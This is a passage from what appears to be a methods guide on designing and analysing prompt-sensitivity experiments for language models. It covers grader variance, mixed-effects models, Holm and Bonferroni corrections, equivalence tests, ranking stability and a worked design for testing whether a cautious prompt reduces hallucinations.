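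Estimates of how much the grader matters depend on whether a study uses one grader or several. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, scored the same replies twice with one grader, which measures its inconsistency, and attributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in his comparisons to the grader. Messing's analysis of a safety test used three different models as graders, which also shows how far their standards differ, and found that differences between them made up 44% of the variance. In that test, using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going up to five prompts and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the simple design and gained only another 5%.

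The wording of the grading instructions also adds variation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring this by paraphrasing the instructions while holding the responses fixed, and warns that three phrasings are too few.

### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of the treatment while allowing for several kinds of chance variation at once. For question $i$ under wording $w$, it can take this form:

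$$\log\frac{P(\text{false})}{1-P(\text{false})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_w + q_i + d_i T_w + v_w$$

$T_w$ is 1 for cautious wordings and 0 for neutral ones, and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of caution. The other terms let the rate of false answers vary by question ($q_i$) and by wording ($v_w$), and let the effect of caution vary by question ($d_i$). The model uses log-odds because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

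The software estimates how widely $q$, $d$ and $v$ vary, assuming that each follows a bell curve, and accounts for that variation in the standard error of $\beta_1$. Leaving out $v_w$ repeats the mistake of ignoring wording. With only a few wordings, the software may estimate by chance that $v$ doesn't vary at all, which has the same effect. A tester should therefore check the result against the t-test on one rate per wording. The model can also include terms for graders or repeated runs.

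### Correcting for many tests

A tester who compares ten prompts with a baseline at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and none of the prompts has an effect. The Bonferroni correction lowers this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), a creativity test for language models, compared 15 pairs of prompt conditions and so required a p-value below about 0.003.

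Holm's method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and gives the same protection against false positives. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the tester chooses one main comparison before the experiment, that comparison needs no correction.

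### Showing that a paraphrase works equally well

A small test will find no significant difference between almost any two prompts, so a nonsignificant difference between the treatment and a low-overlap paraphrase doesn't show that they work equally well. Suppose the treatment gives 18 false answers on 100 questions and the paraphrase gives 26 on another 100. The p-value is about 0.17, even though the paraphrase lowered the original 30% rate by only 4 points, compared with 12 for the treatment.

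An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, and the data must rule that out. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each direction is tested separately at the 5% level.

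With 1,000 separate questions per prompt and rates of 18% and 20%, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to +4.9 points. This is within a margin of 6 points, half of the original effect, so the tester could claim that this paraphrase keeps at least half of the effect. Claiming that it keeps at least three quarters would require the interval to fit within 3 points, a quarter of the original effect, and it does not.

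Kaplan reports equivalence bounds for models that he had fine-tuned on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. He used 5 points as a reference for "no effect", though he didn't set it before measuring. On questions about self-interest, a Qwen model whose training set was 75% harmful chose the acceptable answer 1.2 points less often than one trained on correct advice. The 95% interval for the difference was −3.2 to +1.4, well within the 5 points. When he switched off the models' written reasoning, the gap was 30 points. An equivalence result holds only for the settings tested, so two prompts that are equivalent at a high reasoning setting may not be at a low one.

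### Does the prompt work better in one model than another?

Showing that a prompt works better in one model than in another requires a test of the *prompt-by-model interaction*, which is the difference between the two models' drops in hallucination rate. Suppose a cautious prompt lowers Model A's rate by 6 points and Model B's by 3, each with a standard error of 2.5. The drop is significant only for A, but the difference between the drops is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could easily explain it. Giving both models the same questions and wordings makes this comparison more precise, because any influence that is the same in both models cancels out.

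The interaction also depends on whether the tester measures changes in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A fall from 30% to 24% is six times as large in percentage points as a fall from 5% to 4%, but both are reductions of a fifth. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of models under one wording matches their ranking under another. It is 1 if the two orders are exactly the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

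Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen had ten models describe an alien creature. Three graders counted how many of ten features, such as how the creature moves, differed from those of Earth animals. The researchers then reworded the basic prompt five ways and collected ten responses per model for each rewording. The correlations between wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Ministral 3 14B came first under four of the six wordings, and Mistral Large 4 came first under the other two.

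With only ten models, two unrelated rankings can agree fairly well by luck. To find out how well, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen ran a permutation test:

1. Keep the models' scores under one wording as they are.
2. Shuffle the model names attached to the scores under the other wording, and calculate the correlation.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and find the range that contains 95% of the results.

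The top of that range was between 0.63 and 0.66, and 23 of 30 comparisons exceeded it. The 30 comparisons cover only 15 pairs of wordings, each tested twice because the researchers shuffled each wording in turn. Eleven pairs exceeded the limit both times. One more, with a correlation of 0.66, exceeded it only once because the random shuffles produced slightly different limits.

Passing shows only that two rankings agree better than chance. For stability, the researchers had set a stricter standard in advance, which required a correlation of at least 0.9 and an average score change of no more than 1 point out of 10. One of the 15 pairs met it. With only ten responses per model, some of the instability may be sampling noise. Running the same wording twice and correlating the two rankings would show how much.

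The same method works for hallucination rates if there are enough models. Five models have 120 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly less than 1% of the time. With three models, they would match one time in six, so even a perfect match would not be statistically significant.

### A complete design for the running example

The tester wants to know whether asking for caution lowers the hallucination rate and, if so, whether the meaning or the particular words are responsible. A small pilot comes first, as Messing recommends, to estimate how much the rate varies between wordings. If the standard deviation is about 3 points, the full experiment could have five arms:

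| Arm | Wordings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 | The original baseline and seven rewordings, four of them as long as the treatment |
| Neutral, with permission to say "I don't know" | 8 | Separates the offer of a way to abstain from the request for caution |
| Original treatment | 1 | The prompt that gave the first result |
| Low-overlap cautious paraphrases | 8 | Keep the meaning and drop the original words |
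| Reversed meaning | 8 | Four with the original words and four with new ones |

The tester puts each of 1,000 questions to the model under all 33 prompts, which makes 33,000 answers, and runs the original baseline and the original treatment a second time. The two runs of each prompt should differ only by chance, and a larger difference would mean something else had changed. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's readings could differ by about 3 points between servers, so the tester should send the requests in random order, not one prompt at a time.

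If questions and runs contribute about 1 point to the standard error, the comparison between the neutral and the cautious wordings has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Kaplan calculates the smallest effect that a test will detect 80% of the time as 2.8 standard errors, which here is 5 points, or slightly more because each arm has only eight wordings. The comparison can therefore easily detect an effect of 12 points. On a smaller budget, the tester can give each question one wording from each arm, which requires 5,000 answers and gives a standard error of about 2.1 points.

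The main grader labels the answers in random order without the system prompts, and a grader from another model family labels them all again. People label about 175 randomly chosen answers from each arm so the tester can correct each arm separately for the grader's mistakes.

Before running the experiment, the tester publishes the prompts, the questions, the grading instructions, the model version and its settings, along with the following plan:

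- **Main test.** Compare false answers over all questions between the cautious paraphrases and the neutral wordings, using the mixed-effects model and a t-test on one rate per wording.
- **Test of the original words.** Check whether the original treatment and the average of the paraphrases are equivalent within 6 points. A margin of 3 would be too tight, because an ordinary wording typically differs from the average by that much.
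- **Other tests.** Compare the permission arm with the neutral arm and with the cautious paraphrases, compare the reversed prompts with the neutral ones, and repeat the main test on attempted answers. Apply Holm's method to these p-values.

The tester labels any analysis added later as exploratory, as Kaplan does. For each of the 33 prompts, the tester reports the numbers of correct, false and abstaining responses. The tester also reports the standard deviation between wordings, the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each arm, and every effect with its interval, whether or not it is significant. Publishing the graded answers for each question lets others calculate flip rates or add their own wordings.
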